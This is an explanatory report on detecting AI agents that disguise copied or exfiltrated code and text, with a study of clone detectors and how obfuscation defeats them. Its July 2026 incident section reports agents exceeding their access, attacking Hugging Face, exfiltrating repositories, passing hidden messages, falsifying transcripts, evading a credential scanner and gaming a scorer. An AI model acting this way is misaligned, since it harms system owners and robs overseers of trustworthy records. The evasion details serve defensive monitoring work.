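# Monitoring AI agents that could disguise copied or exfiltrated material through paraphrase

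## What disguised copying is and what a monitor can see

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands and send data over a network. Companies give agents access to source code, contracts and research notes because the work requires it, but rarely permit them to publish what they read. Restricted material is code or text that an agent may read for its task but may not pass on. Exfiltration is moving restricted material out of the environment where it belongs. In disguised copying, the agent rewrites restricted material so that its origin is hard to recognise, then passes on the result.

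Rewriting matters because much leak detection works on text. Chauhan and Revankar (2026) point out in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* that most deployed defences scan a model's inputs or outputs, and that paraphrase is among the changes that can defeat an output scan. Language models paraphrase, translate and reorganise text as part of their ordinary work.

Suppose a payments company lets a coding agent read its private repository and write to a public one that holds a free library for customers. One private function sets how long to wait before retrying a failed card payment. The wait doubles after each failure, up to a limit of 47 minutes, which the company chose after a year of trouble with one bank. The agent reads this function on Monday and adds a retry function to the public library on Tuesday.

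### Four things that can leave

The public function might share the private one's exact wording, including its names, comments and lines. It might share only the structure, meaning the order and nesting of the steps and how the code is divided into parts. It might share the function in the sense of what the code does, so that the same number of failures always gives the same wait. Or the agent might carry over only the underlying knowledge that 47 minutes is the limit this bank tolerates, which fits into one English sentence. For a document, the nearest thing to function is what a reader can do with it, such as follow its instructions.

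Different kinds of rewriting strip away different things.

| Change to the original | Exact wording | Structure | Function | Underlying knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Names go, the rest stays | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Paraphrase | Mostly goes | Survives in part | Usually survives | Survives |
| Translation into another language | Goes, apart from items such as numbers | Often survives in outline | Usually survives | Survives |
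| Summary | Mostly goes | Mostly goes | Survives only as a description | Main points survive |

Knowledge is the hardest of the four to remove and to detect. It may also be the most valuable, because a competitor could write its own retry code in an afternoon but would need a year of failed payments to work out the limit.

Researchers who study duplicated code use a scale of clone types, which covers the first three columns. A type 1 clone is an exact copy. Type 2 is a copy with renaming, as when `total = price * quantity` becomes `amount = cost * units`. Type 3 is a copy with edited statements, such as an added line that writes to a log or a removed check for negative numbers. Type 4 is different code with the same function. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. The scale describes how two pieces of code resemble each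 other, but not why. Two programmers working independently can write a type 4 pair, or even a type 1 pair if the code is short enough.

Legitimate work can produce the same resemblances. Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does, so an agent that refactors well routinely produces type 2 and type 3 clones. A good summary of an internal design document keeps the knowledge and drops the wording, as a disguised copy would. The payments company may even have asked the agent to publish its retry logic, in which case the two texts would be the same as in the forbidden case and only the permission would differ. The resemblance could also be a coincidence. Doubling the wait after each failure is a textbook technique, so the agent could have written it on Tuesday without having read anything on Monday. A monitor therefore has to establish both that the public code derives from the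 private code and that the company did not allow the transfer, and comparing the texts provides evidence only about the first.

### What the monitor has to work with

A monitor is any person or automated system that inspects an agent's inputs, actions, outputs or internal states for violations. The violations it can find depend heavily on which of these its operator lets it inspect.

A reviewer of the public library who sees only the output has Tuesday's code and nothing to compare it with. The reviewer might spot a password, a comment that names an internal project, or signs that a machine wrote the text, but none of these would tie the retry function to a private source. A monitor also has to treat everything the agent sends as output. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model and found that output-based checks missed 95% of successful leaks, which left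 through the agent's web requests.

With a library of protected sources, the monitor can check the new function against every private function. It can only find copies of what the library contains, so the company has to keep the library complete and trust the monitor with a full copy of the material it wants to protect.

The full session record adds what the agent read, which commands it ran and often the reasoning it wrote down. This is the first kind of access that would show the agent opening the retry function on Monday. That is useful evidence that the agent could have copied the function, but it doesn't prove that it did, since an agent may open hundreds of files in a session and use only three.

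Internal states are the numbers a model computes as it works, before any text appears. Only someone who runs the model can inspect them, so Chauhan and Revankar had to leave out the part of their system that uses them when they tested closed commercial models. Monitors can use labels on what an agent has read, and signals from inside the model, to try to catch restricted material before rewriting changes it.

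### Scores and error rates

Many detectors begin with a similarity score, the share of two works that a tool can match to each other, usually given as a percentage. The tool splits both works into tokens, the smallest units it compares, such as words in a text or names, operators and brackets in code. Suppose the private function has 200 tokens, the public one has 300, and the tool matches 150 tokens between them. One common formula doubles the matched count and divides by the combined length, which gives 300/500, or 60%. Dividing the matched count by the length of the shorter work instead gives 150/200, or 75%, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

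Someone then has to choose the score at which the monitor raises a flag. For example, if 20 of 1,000 public contributions contain disguised copying, a monitor might flag 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 innocent ones.

- Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor finds: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

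A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, yet three of every four flags in this example send a reviewer to innocent work.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so researchers often report AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random true case above a random innocent one. If two true cases score 80 and 40, and three innocent ones score 60, 30 and 20, the true case scores higher in five of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores every true case above every innocent one gets 1.

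Operators most need to know how often a detector flags innocent cases, and a detector with a higher AUROC can still flag more of them. Chauhan and Revankar compared ways of catching attempts to extract login credentials from a small open model. A plain search for the credential's characters had an AUROC of 0.73 and flagged 8% of innocent cases. LlamaGuard, a general-purpose safety classifier, had a higher AUROC, 0.85, but flagged 18%. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for passages with similar meanings, reached 0.90 and flagged 9%. Their own detector, which reads the model's internal states, reached 0.998 and flagged 1.5%, but in a laboratory test where the experimenters knew exactly where the credentials were in the prompt. Credentials are also easier to detect than most restricted material because they are short, fixed strings, whereas a reworded function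 can resemble its source to any degree.

### Agents that may not cooperate

All these figures depend on who is doing the rewriting. AI control is oversight designed to hold even if the AI is trying to defeat it. Under that standard, a detector's average performance matters less than its performance on whatever kind of rewriting it handles worst, because an agent that knows about the detector can choose that kind. Chauhan and Revankar make a similar assumption about an outside attacker, who may know that the defender uses monitors and canaries but does not know the alarm thresholds or which items are planted. (A canary is a unique planted item whose appearance elsewhere shows that someone read or leaked its container.)

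The agent in the payments example has legitimate access to the private repository, a channel to the outside, the skill to rewrite what it reads and possibly some knowledge of the monitor. It might copy the code because a user asks for it, because a stranger has hidden instructions in a web page, or because copying helps the agent pursue a goal. The public code could look identical in all three cases. AI control researchers design for the possibility that an agent is uncooperative, without assuming how often agents behave that way.

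### The July 2026 incident

Some evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and many agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a store of software packages and used it to leave each other messages.

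Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They seem to have joined mainly to get information about the program that scored the test. An automated review of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour classed 97 as interested in the scorer's source code, other information about the scorer or direct access to it, though the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely.

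By OpenAI's account, the agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 production machines, and they downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also fetched a 16-megabyte private archive of test material, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. OpenAI's description of this step gives no reason for the encryption. Unlike in the payments example, the agents had no permission to read this material.

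OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues describe how agents transported stolen code and text, but neither describes any agent rewording it to hide where it came from. Most of the files on the message board were compressed archives, which the agents encoded as text and split into pieces because each message had a length limit. Compression and encryption defeat a search for known strings as thoroughly as paraphrase does. But anyone who can reverse them recovers the exact original and can use ordinary matching again, which isn't possible with a paraphrase.

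OpenAI's review of earlier training runs found a plainer case of copying. An agent was asked to recreate a software library without access to the reference program. It found a flaw that gave it access, copied the reference answer exactly into its submission, and was rewarded for it. This is a type 1 code clone. The agent had nothing to gain from disguising the copy because the scoring did not penalise exact matches. Scoring that penalised recognisable copies but missed reworded ones would presumably reward rewording.

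Concealment of other kinds was common in July. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task, and they put a lot of effort into falsifying them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had tampered with the record of a command or its output. All the tampering they saw consisted of small, obvious tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, so their finding matters to anyone who plans to rely on session records.

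The closest case to disguised copying involved a single credential. After an automatic scanner began rejecting files that contained it, an agent reasoned about changing how the credential appeared in the file so the scanner would not recognise it. This has the same aim as disguised copying, but on a very small scale and against a very simple check. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning of this kind about automated checks, but only rare, weak signs of an intent to deceive people. They do not rule out stronger cases, because they had delegated much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they considered unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, so their findings do not show whether agents elsewhere have disguised what they copied.

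Because the agents divided the work, one agent's session record may show only part of what happened. One agent would obtain credentials or data and post them, and others would pick them up. OpenAI describes an agent that read four files of results from Hugging Face's production machines after another agent had uploaded them to a public dataset. The agent that read them never touched the machines, so its own record would show little more than an agent opening public files. If the payments company had one agent reading the private repository and another writing the public library, the company would have to join the two records to find the connection.

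## Matching code by its structure when it has been altered

If the payments company has both the private retry function and the public one, it can compare their structure, which renaming doesn't change. Universities have the most experience with such comparisons, because students copy one another's programming assignments and disguise the copies. A teacher has every submission, like a monitor with a complete library of protected sources. The tools teachers use most, JPlag and MOSS, both convert programs into sequences of tokens and look for runs that two programs share.

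### From source code to a similarity score

JPlag first parses each program, as a compiler would, into a tree that represents its grammatical structure. The body of a loop, for example, sits below the loop itself. JPlag then goes through the tree and records a token for each element that shapes the program, such as the start of a loop, a declaration or a call to another function. In *JPlag*, Prechelt, Malpohl and Phlippsen (2000) give the example of the Java line `int count = 0;`, which becomes two tokens, one for declaring a variable and one for assigning it a value. The line `int attempts = 5;` would produce the same two tokens.

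Names, comments, spacing and fixed numbers therefore don't affect the comparison, and type 1 and type 2 clones both score 100%. This defeats renaming, but it also discards evidence such as the 47-minute limit in the retry function. To catch that limit, a monitor needs a separate search for unusual numbers and strings.

JPlag next compares the two sequences by greedy string tiling. It finds the longest run of tokens that both contain, marks those tokens as used, and searches what remains for the next longest run. It stops when no shared run reaches a set minimum length. Since the position of a run doesn't matter, moving a whole function from the top of a file to the bottom barely changes the result. The minimum length is there because short runs, such as a declaration followed by an assignment, occur in almost every program. For the score, JPlag uses the formula that counts the length of both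 programs:

similarity = 2 × matched tokens / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Prechelt and colleagues also considered measuring the match against the shorter program alone. The choice matters most when a small copy sits inside a large file. Suppose an agent copies a private function of 200 tokens intact into a public file that ends up 2,000 tokens long. The formula above gives 400/2,200, or 18%, while dividing by the length of the shorter program, here the private function, gives 200/200, or 100%.

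MOSS saves time by comparing only a sample of each program. It uses a hash function to convert every run of k consecutive tokens into a number, and identical runs always get the same number. It then slides a window along the list of numbers and keeps the smallest one in each window. *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* (Folea and Slusanschi, 2026) describes this selection method, called winnowing, as the core idea of MOSS. Identical windows have the same smallest number, so two programs that share a long enough run of tokens will keep at least one number in common. With k = 5 and windows of four numbers, any shared run of eight tokens is long enough.

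Dolos, a newer open-source tool, also uses winnowing. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, left MOSS out of their tests partly because users have to send their code to servers in the United States. A company trying to prevent its code from being exfiltrated would have the same objection.

### How a small change can erase a match

The minimum run length makes these scores fragile. If a function has 20 tokens and the minimum is 9, an exact copy shares one run of 20. Adding one token after the 10th splits that run into two runs of 10. Both are long enough to count, so the similarity is (2 × 20)/(20 + 21) = 40/41, or about 98%.

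If the copy instead has one extra token after the original's 7th token and another after its 14th, the shared runs have 7, 7 and 6 tokens. JPlag discards all three because they are shorter than the 9-token minimum, so the similarity is 0%, even though 20 of the copy's 22 tokens come from the original in the same order. Lowering the minimum to 6 would raise the similarity to 40/42, about 95%, but it would also produce more chance matches in every other comparison.

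This weakness mattered little in practice for a long time. Prechelt and colleagues invited outsiders to try to fool JPlag and concluded that it would miss very few copies. Teachers assumed that a student who could disguise a program well enough by hand could have written it. That assumption failed in 2020, when Devore-McDonald and Berger published Mossad, a program that automatically alters a copy until a detector's score falls below a chosen level. Mossad can bring a copy's score on both MOSS and JPlag below the average for students who worked independently.

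The weakness also affects other tools and code that was not altered automatically. In *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, Ebrahim and Joy (2026) sorted copied Java programs into six levels, from changed comments and spacing at level 1 to rewritten decision logic at level 6. They tested JPlag, Dolos and five measures researchers normally use to grade AI-generated code. Every method became less reliable at ranking copies above independent work from level 4 onward. At level 4, the copier reorganises functions, for example by splitting one into two.

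CrystalBLEU, one of the grading measures, overtook Dolos once Ebrahim and Joy removed comments, extra white space and import lines. CrystalBLEU ignores token sequences that are common across the collection, so shared boilerplate does not inflate the score. A company could filter out its own standard code in the same way before comparing a private repository with a public one.

### Three ways to undo the changes

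A detector can recover some of the matches it loses to alterations if it first converts both programs to a standard form, or if it tolerates small interruptions in a match. Researchers in Karlsruhe, where JPlag originated, have built three such defences on top of it. With each one, JPlag treats every program the same way, so nobody has to know in advance which is the copy.

Token sequence normalisation deals with added and reordered statements. Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization*, illustrate it with a short program that prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. The altered version declares an unused variable and swaps two lines inside the loop. The method records which values each statement reads and which it changes, then builds a graph that links each statement to the ones it depends on. It removes the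 tokens of dead code, which is any statement whose result nothing else needs, and puts the remaining statements into a fixed order that respects their dependencies. Both versions then give the same token sequence.

In tests on student programs, this defence raised the scores of automatically altered copies from 10–30% to at least 95%. The scores of independently written programs rose by less than one percentage point on average. The defence can only undo changes that leave the useful statements unchanged. If an agent splits one calculation into two steps and uses both results, the graph contains no dead code to remove.

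Subsequence match merging makes fewer assumptions about how the code was altered. *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*, by Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues, starts from the fact that any successful disguise has to break up the runs of tokens that two programs share. The defence looks for matching runs that follow each other in the same order in both programs, with no other match between them. If each run has at least two tokens and the gap is no more than six, it joins the runs and leaves the gap out of the count. It applies the usual minimum length only after joining.

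In the 20-token example, the runs of 7, 7 and 6 lie one token apart. Joining the first two produces a run of 14, which is above the minimum of 9. It also removes the extra token between them from the count, so the score is (2 × 14)/(20 + 21) = 28/41, about 68%. Joining the last run brings the match to 20 tokens and the score to 100%. Because the rule uses only lengths and gaps, it works in any programming language and against unanticipated alterations. When Sağlam and colleagues changed a random quarter of the tokens in each copy, merging raised median scores by 30 to 44 points. But a larger gap limit would also join more runs that match by chance, and when an agent writes the function afresh with a different method, there are no runs to merge.

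The most elaborate defence reverses refactoring. In *Same Same But Different*, Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026) convert each program into a code property graph, which combines the parse tree with the order in which the program evaluates its parts and the dependencies between them. Their tool, Nocte, then searches the graph for patterns and replaces each with a standard equivalent. For example, it turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop. It also replaces a variable that is used only once with the value stored in it, but only if that value cannot change before it is used, so that the program's behaviour stays the same.

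Nocte has 14 such transformations and applies each repeatedly until no matching pattern is left. It also removes dead code and sorts independent statements, then produces tokens for JPlag to compare. Processing a set of student programs with about 660,000 lines took a little over nine minutes on a notebook computer, which would be fast enough for a monitor that checks each release. Nocte's main limit is that each transformation undoes one kind of change, so someone would have to add new ones for refactorings the existing ones do not cover. Maisch and colleagues wrote the transformations for Java, so someone would also have to adapt them for other languages.

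Maisch, Hagel and Bartel (2025) take a related approach that leaves the programs unchanged and relaxes the comparison, so that tokens of similar types can match. This helps when one token replaces another, but it is less suited to changes that affect several connected tokens at once, such as moving a loop counter from inside a `for` statement to a separate line above a `while`.

### What the defences recover

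Sağlam and Schmid ran the largest comparison of normalisation and merging, using more than four million pairs of programs from six course datasets. Four datasets were in Java and two in C++, and average program length ranged from 85 lines in the smallest assignment to 1,529 in a final project. They removed known plagiarism, made altered copies of some of the remaining programs and measured how closely each copy still matched its source.

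They also compared the students' own solutions with one another. These pairs are same-task controls, meaning works made independently for the same task, so any similarity between them comes from the shared assignment and chance. The table gives the lowest and highest median score among the assignments in each row.

| Pairs compared | JPlag alone | With normalisation | With merging | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
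| Copies with inserted statements, Java | 5–20% | 97–100% | 22–58% | 97–100% |
| Copies with inserted statements, C++ | 19% | 39–43% | 39–41% | 74–75% |
| Refactored copies, Java | 14–35% | 13–34% | 25–43% | 25–41% |
| Copies rewritten by GPT-4, Java and C++ | 20–67% | 15–69% | 23–84% | 19–83% |
| Independent solutions, all six assignments | 0–16% | 0–16% | 6–17% | 7–17% |

Inserted statements do the most damage to an unprotected detector. In one Java assignment, a command-line game of tic-tac-toe, copies had a median score of 5.3% and independent solutions had 6.1%, so sorting pairs by score would not have ranked the copies above honest work. Normalisation almost completely reverses the damage for Java. Scores for the C++ copies recover less, even with both defences, but Sağlam and Schmid used a different insertion tool for each language, so the results don't show whether C++ itself is harder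 to protect.

Sağlam and Schmid also ran Mossad directly against the defended version of JPlag, using 20 small C++ programs and a target score of 25%. The defences raised the median time needed to reach the target from 24 to 110 minutes in one assignment and from 48 to 190 minutes in the other. The programs roughly doubled in length without the defences and more than quadrupled with both. They conclude that cheating this way would be more tedious than doing the assignment. The time would hardly deter an AI agent, which can leave a process running overnight. The extra length is a better safeguard, since a retry function four times longer than necessary would look odd to a reviewer. A monitor's operator should also assume that an agent can run its own copy of JPlag, which is open source.

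Refactoring is harder to reverse than insertion. Normalisation does not help, because refactored code contains little dead code. Merging widened the gap between the median copy and the median independent pair by up to 22 points, but the copies still scored only 25 to 43%, and the lowest-scoring copies overlapped with the highest-scoring independent pairs.

Nocte did much better on the same four Java assignments. Maisch and colleagues found that it placed the median refactored copy 76 to 92 points above the median independent pair, compared with 23 to 39 points for merging in the same test. The researchers built the altering tool and the defence separately, with different technology, so shared code doesn't explain the result. But the test used only kinds of refactoring that Nocte can reverse, so it doesn't show how well Nocte would work against an agent that made other changes.

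### When a language model does the rewriting

Sağlam and Schmid also asked GPT-4 to rewrite student programs, using 15 prompts on five programs from each of five assignments. They left out the final project because it was exam material and they did not want to send it to OpenAI. The defences widened the gap between copies and independent work by up to 19 points, less than they did for the other alterations. For one C++ assignment, the gap shrank from an already small 9.9 points to 7.5 with both defences on.

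In the same assignment, a quarter of the GPT-4 rewrites scored 9.7% or less with plain JPlag, which is below the median for independent solutions. Copies of other assignments often scored well above that level. For AI control, the low scores matter more than the average.

Maisch and colleagues found that GPT-4 disguised copied code less effectively, on average, than the algorithmic methods did. They used the 16 prompts, out of almost 50, that lowered similarity scores the most. In one Java assignment, copies rewritten by GPT-4 had a median similarity score of 60.8% with unprotected JPlag, compared with 19.6% for copies with inserted statements and 18.2% for refactored copies. The scores varied widely, and GPT-4 did not always preserve what the program did.

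Yet none of the three defences helped much against it, both because many copies already scored high, leaving little room for improvement, and because GPT-4 made a wider variety of changes. Nocte could add transformations for some of these, such as unusual ways of restructuring loops. But GPT-4 also replaced algorithms with different ones and swapped hand-written code for library calls, which Maisch and colleagues consider outside Nocte's scope. These changes produce type 4 clones, which also arise when an agent translates code into another programming language. Such clones may share too few runs of tokens for any of these defences to restore the match.

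Sağlam and Schmid's finding that GPT-4 disguises code less well than a simple insertion tool is poor evidence about what a current agent could do. GPT-4 dates from 2023, newer models have long since replaced it, and some of its weaknesses in these experiments were those of an early model. For three original programs, all longer than 300 lines, Sağlam and Schmid could not get a valid rewrite in more than 50 attempts.

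Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*. They took 352 Java files from open-source projects and had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite each one. They then compiled the originals and the rewrites into bytecode, the low-level instructions that a Java system executes, and compared the sets of short instruction sequences in each file. Compiling removes names and layout, as JPlag's tokens do, and can also turn different ways of writing the same step into the same instructions.

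Fedorov and colleagues summarise the results in a balanced score, the harmonic mean of the share of rewritten copies that the method recognises and the share of unrelated files that it correctly clears. Excluding the settings that worked badly, the score averaged 0.93 for rewrites by Claude Haiku 4.5 and by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 0.86 for those by GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. If both rates were 0.86, the method would miss 14% of copies and flag 14% of unrelated files. In this test, the OpenAI model's rewrites were the hardest to catch and also had the fewest errors that stopped the code from compiling.

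These figures are probably too favourable. The researchers chose the best threshold for each setting after seeing the scores, and did not check it on fresh files. They also excluded rewrites that failed to compile, 10 to 54 per model. The unrelated files came from different projects and presumably did different jobs, so the test shows that a rewritten file resembles its source more than it resembles arbitrary Java code, but not that it resembles its source more than another programmer's solution to the same problem would. None of the three models tested was its maker's most capable.

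The bytecode method worked best with sequences of two or three instructions, and its performance declined as the sequences got longer. Comparing the sequences as unordered sets gave a balanced score of 0.95 with the best formula, while a measure that depends on order scored only 0.28. The models evidently rearranged the code a great deal but left many of its smallest pieces intact. JPlag relies on longer runs, so its performance would probably drop more than the bytecode method's did, though Fedorov and colleagues did not test it. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) applies token-based detectors to a harder case, in which agents rewrite whole repositories while able to see the original.

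### Why one cut-off does not fit every program

Sağlam and Schmid call evaluations fundamentally flawed if they use a single similarity threshold, such as 40%, above which two programs count as copies. No threshold suits every set of programs, so researchers tend to choose one after seeing the scores, and they can choose one that favours their own tool. A threshold also hides how far apart the scores of copies and independent programs are, since a copy that barely exceeds it counts the same as one that scores 100%.

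Sağlam and Schmid's data show why a single similarity threshold doesn't suit every assignment. Pairs of independent solutions had a median similarity of 16% in the final project, a large board game, but 0% in a small exercise on graph algorithms. Refactored copies in the graph exercise had a median score of 18%, which would be unremarkable for the board game. Sağlam and Schmid therefore measure the distance between the scores of copies and those of independent solutions, and expect teachers to work down a ranked list and read the code themselves. Ebrahim and Joy avoid thresholds for the same reason and report AUROC instead.

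A monitor that has to release or hold a file needs a similarity cut-off. It can at least base that cut-off on innocent code of the same kind, for example by scoring last year's approved public contributions against the private repository. A retry function would then have a higher cut-off than a user interface, because there are fewer sensible ways to write a retry function.

The operator would have to repeat this process after turning on a defence, because the defences also raise the scores of innocent programs. Normalisation and merging together raised the median score for independent solutions by 0.9 to 6.8 points. The largest rise was in the graph exercise, where the median had been zero. Nocte has a clearer effect on the two largest sets of programs, where a random independent pair scored with Nocte gets a higher score than a random independent pair scored without it about 62% of the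 time. If Nocte had no effect, the figure would be 50%. Both research groups regard these shifts as too small to matter in practice, and they may be right for a teacher who looks only at the highest-scoring pairs.

Medians and overall shifts, however, do not show how many innocent pairs get very high scores. The tic-tac-toe assignment alone produced 188,805 independent pairs. If a defence pushed just one in a thousand of them above the cut-off, a reviewer would have about 189 more false alarms to read. A company that compares every public function with every private one would soon reach similar numbers.

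Someone also has to read the matching code, because a high score can have an innocent explanation. Folea and Slusanschi retell a story from Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture. Thompson and Dennis Ritchie once failed to coordinate their work and separately wrote the same 20-line assembly language program. When Thompson compared the two versions, they matched character for character.

Weaker coincidental matches become more common when language models write the code. Sağlam and Schmid had GPT-4 solve three of the Java assignments from their descriptions alone, 50 times each. The median similarity between the resulting programs was 20 to 33%, compared with 0 to 6% between students' independent solutions. When JPlag ran without defences, two programs that GPT-4 had written separately matched each other more closely than a refactored copy of a student's program matched its source in all three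 assignments. With merging switched on, this was still true in two of the three.

This matters for the payments company if an AI model wrote its private retry function. The same model might write something close to it when asked for a public version, even if it has never been shown the private one. A cut-off based on human programmers' code would treat that as copying. The company would need to have the model write the function several times without access to the repository, and measure how closely those versions match the private one, before drawing conclusions from the public library version's score.

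## Recognising code translated into another language

Suppose the payments company writes its private code in Java and its public library in Python. JPlag uses a separate grammar and set of tokens for each language, so the private retry function and a Python translation of it share no tokens. Using the same token names for both languages would solve only part of the problem, because Java and Python programmers often write the same step in different ways.

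### What survives a translation

This simplified version of the private function receives a payment and the number of times that payment has failed. It calculates the wait in minutes, releases the bank's hold on the customer's money and puts the payment back in a queue.

```java
void scheduleRetry(Payment payment, int failures) {
    if (failures < 1) {
        throw new IllegalArgumentException();
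    }
    int wait = 1;
    for (int i = 1; i < failures; i++) {
        wait = wait * 2;
    }
    bank.releaseHold(payment);
    queue.add(payment, Math.min(wait, 47));
}
```

The agent might publish this in Python:

```python
def plan_retry(charge, attempts):
    if attempts < 1:
        raise ValueError
    delay = min(2 ** (attempts - 1), 47)
    bank.release_hold(charge)
    queue.add(charge, delay)
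```

The translation drops the type declarations and replaces the loop with a formula. It keeps the constants 1, 2 and 47, the error for a count below 1, and the order of the two calls at the end.

Some of these details are better evidence of copying than others. Any careful programmer would reject a count of zero, and doubling the wait is standard practice. The order of the calls is better evidence if the bank would accept either order, since someone working independently might have chosen the other. The 47 is the best evidence. A plain text search can find it in any language, but the search fails if the Python library measures time in seconds and the limit becomes 2,820.

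### Why no general test exists

A monitor cannot always determine whether two programs behave the same way, because no algorithm can do this for every pair of programs. Take any program P. Let program A run P and then print "done", and let program B print "done" immediately. A and B behave the same only if P eventually stops. An algorithm that could decide equivalence for every pair could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

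Equivalence is easy to prove or rule out for many pairs of programs, but any detector meant for arbitrary code has to measure something else, such as similar structure or matching results on a set of tests.

### Shared trees and intermediate code

One option is to convert both programs into a common form. To compare a Java program with a Python one, for example, a tool builds a syntax tree for each and labels the parts with names that suit both languages, such as "loop", "condition" and "call". It then compares the trees, or token sequences made from them, and produces a similarity score.

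A tool can also compare the two programs after compiling them into intermediate code, the simple instructions that many compilers produce between source code and machine code. This works when both languages compile to the same intermediate code. Java and Kotlin both compile to Java bytecode, for example, so the bytecode comparison that Fedorov and colleagues tested on rewritten Java files could in principle cover a translation into Kotlin. Python's standard implementation, however, uses a different bytecode.

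Converting both programs to a common form removes differences in notation, but a Java loop still has no match if the Python version uses a formula instead. Libraries cause a similar problem, since a single call in one language may replace ten lines in another. The tool's developers also have to add support for each language separately, and an uncooperative agent could choose one they left out.

### Embeddings trained on matching programs

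A neural network can learn which differences between programming languages to ignore. It converts each function into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The monitor scores each pair of functions by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The monitor can then rank the scores or compare them with a threshold.

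An untrained network has no reason to place a Java function near its Python translation. Contrastive training gives it one. For each program, the training data includes a partner that does the same job in another language, along with several unrelated programs. A common formula for the error that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −log( exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ) )

Here s₊ is the similarity between the program and its partner, and the sum covers the partner and all the unrelated programs. The constant τ controls how heavily the loss penalises unrelated programs that come close. Suppose τ is 0.1 and two unrelated programs have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to the program. If the partner's similarity is also 0.3, the loss is about 0.86. If training raises the partner's similarity to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.01.

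One of the detectors in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Khajezade, Fard and Shehata, 2026) applies a loss of this kind to embeddings of whole pairs, so that matching pairs end up close to one another and away from pairs that don't match.

The embedding model in *CCT-Code* (2023), an early attempt at clone detection across many languages, processed only the first 512 tokens of each program, so a copied function further down the file would not have affected its result.

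The choice of training partners matters more for detecting copies. If the partners are independent solutions to the same problem, training rewards the network for ignoring whatever differs between two programmers' solutions, including arbitrary choices such as the order of the two calls in the retry function. Those choices are the best evidence that one program came from the other.

### Running both programs on the same inputs

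Execution-based comparison runs both programs on the same list of inputs and compares the results, without examining the source code. The monitor finds either an input on which the programs differ or the number of inputs on which they agreed. For the retry function, the monitor would also need a simulated bank and queue to record the calls. It would have to run the agent's code in isolation, in case the code did something harmful.

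The two retry functions schedule the same wait for every count from 1 to 31. At 32, the Java loop has doubled the wait 31 times, and the result is too large for Java's `int` type. The number wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so the Java function schedules a negative wait. Python integers have no such limit, and the Python function still schedules a wait of 47 minutes. A test that included 32 would therefore find a difference, even though one function is a translation of the other. A monitor looking for copies should consider how often two programs agree, and not clear a program because of one difference.

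Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) encountered the limits of testing when they built PolyHuman, a dataset of C++, Java and Python programs from programming contests, for *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*. They labelled two programs equivalent if both passed all of a contest's tests, and non-equivalent if one passed and the other failed.

The researchers later examined 72 pairs on which a language model had repeatedly disagreed with these labels, and concluded that the model was right about 17. In four of these, the model had identified a real difference in behaviour, such as an input for which the two programs gave different outputs. In the other 13, the problem had more than one valid answer, so two correct programs could print different things. The share of faulty labels in the whole dataset is probably much lower than 17 in 72, because the researchers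 examined only pairs where the model disagreed with the label.

Many functions in a private repository would be harder to test than contest programs, which read some text and print an answer. A function may need a database, a network connection or much of the company's other code to run.

### Asking a language model

A monitor can give a language model both programs and ask whether one is a translation of the other. The prompt sometimes includes a description of the task, and the model answers yes or no, often with reasons. The monitor needs no common grammar, special training or test inputs.

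Early results were poor for heavily altered code. Zhang and Saber (2024), in *Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 300 pairs of Java clones at each level of similarity. Both models recognised every exact copy. In the least similar group, which combined type 4 clones with heavily edited type 3 clones, GPT-3.5 recognised 20 pairs (a recall of 0.07) and GPT-4 recognised 68 (0.23).

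Recall was much higher, 0.58 and 0.77, for a similar group of clones that GPT-3.5 generated. Zhang and Saber interpret this as a bias towards code that the models produce. But their test contained no unrelated pairs, so a model that always answered yes would have had perfect recall.

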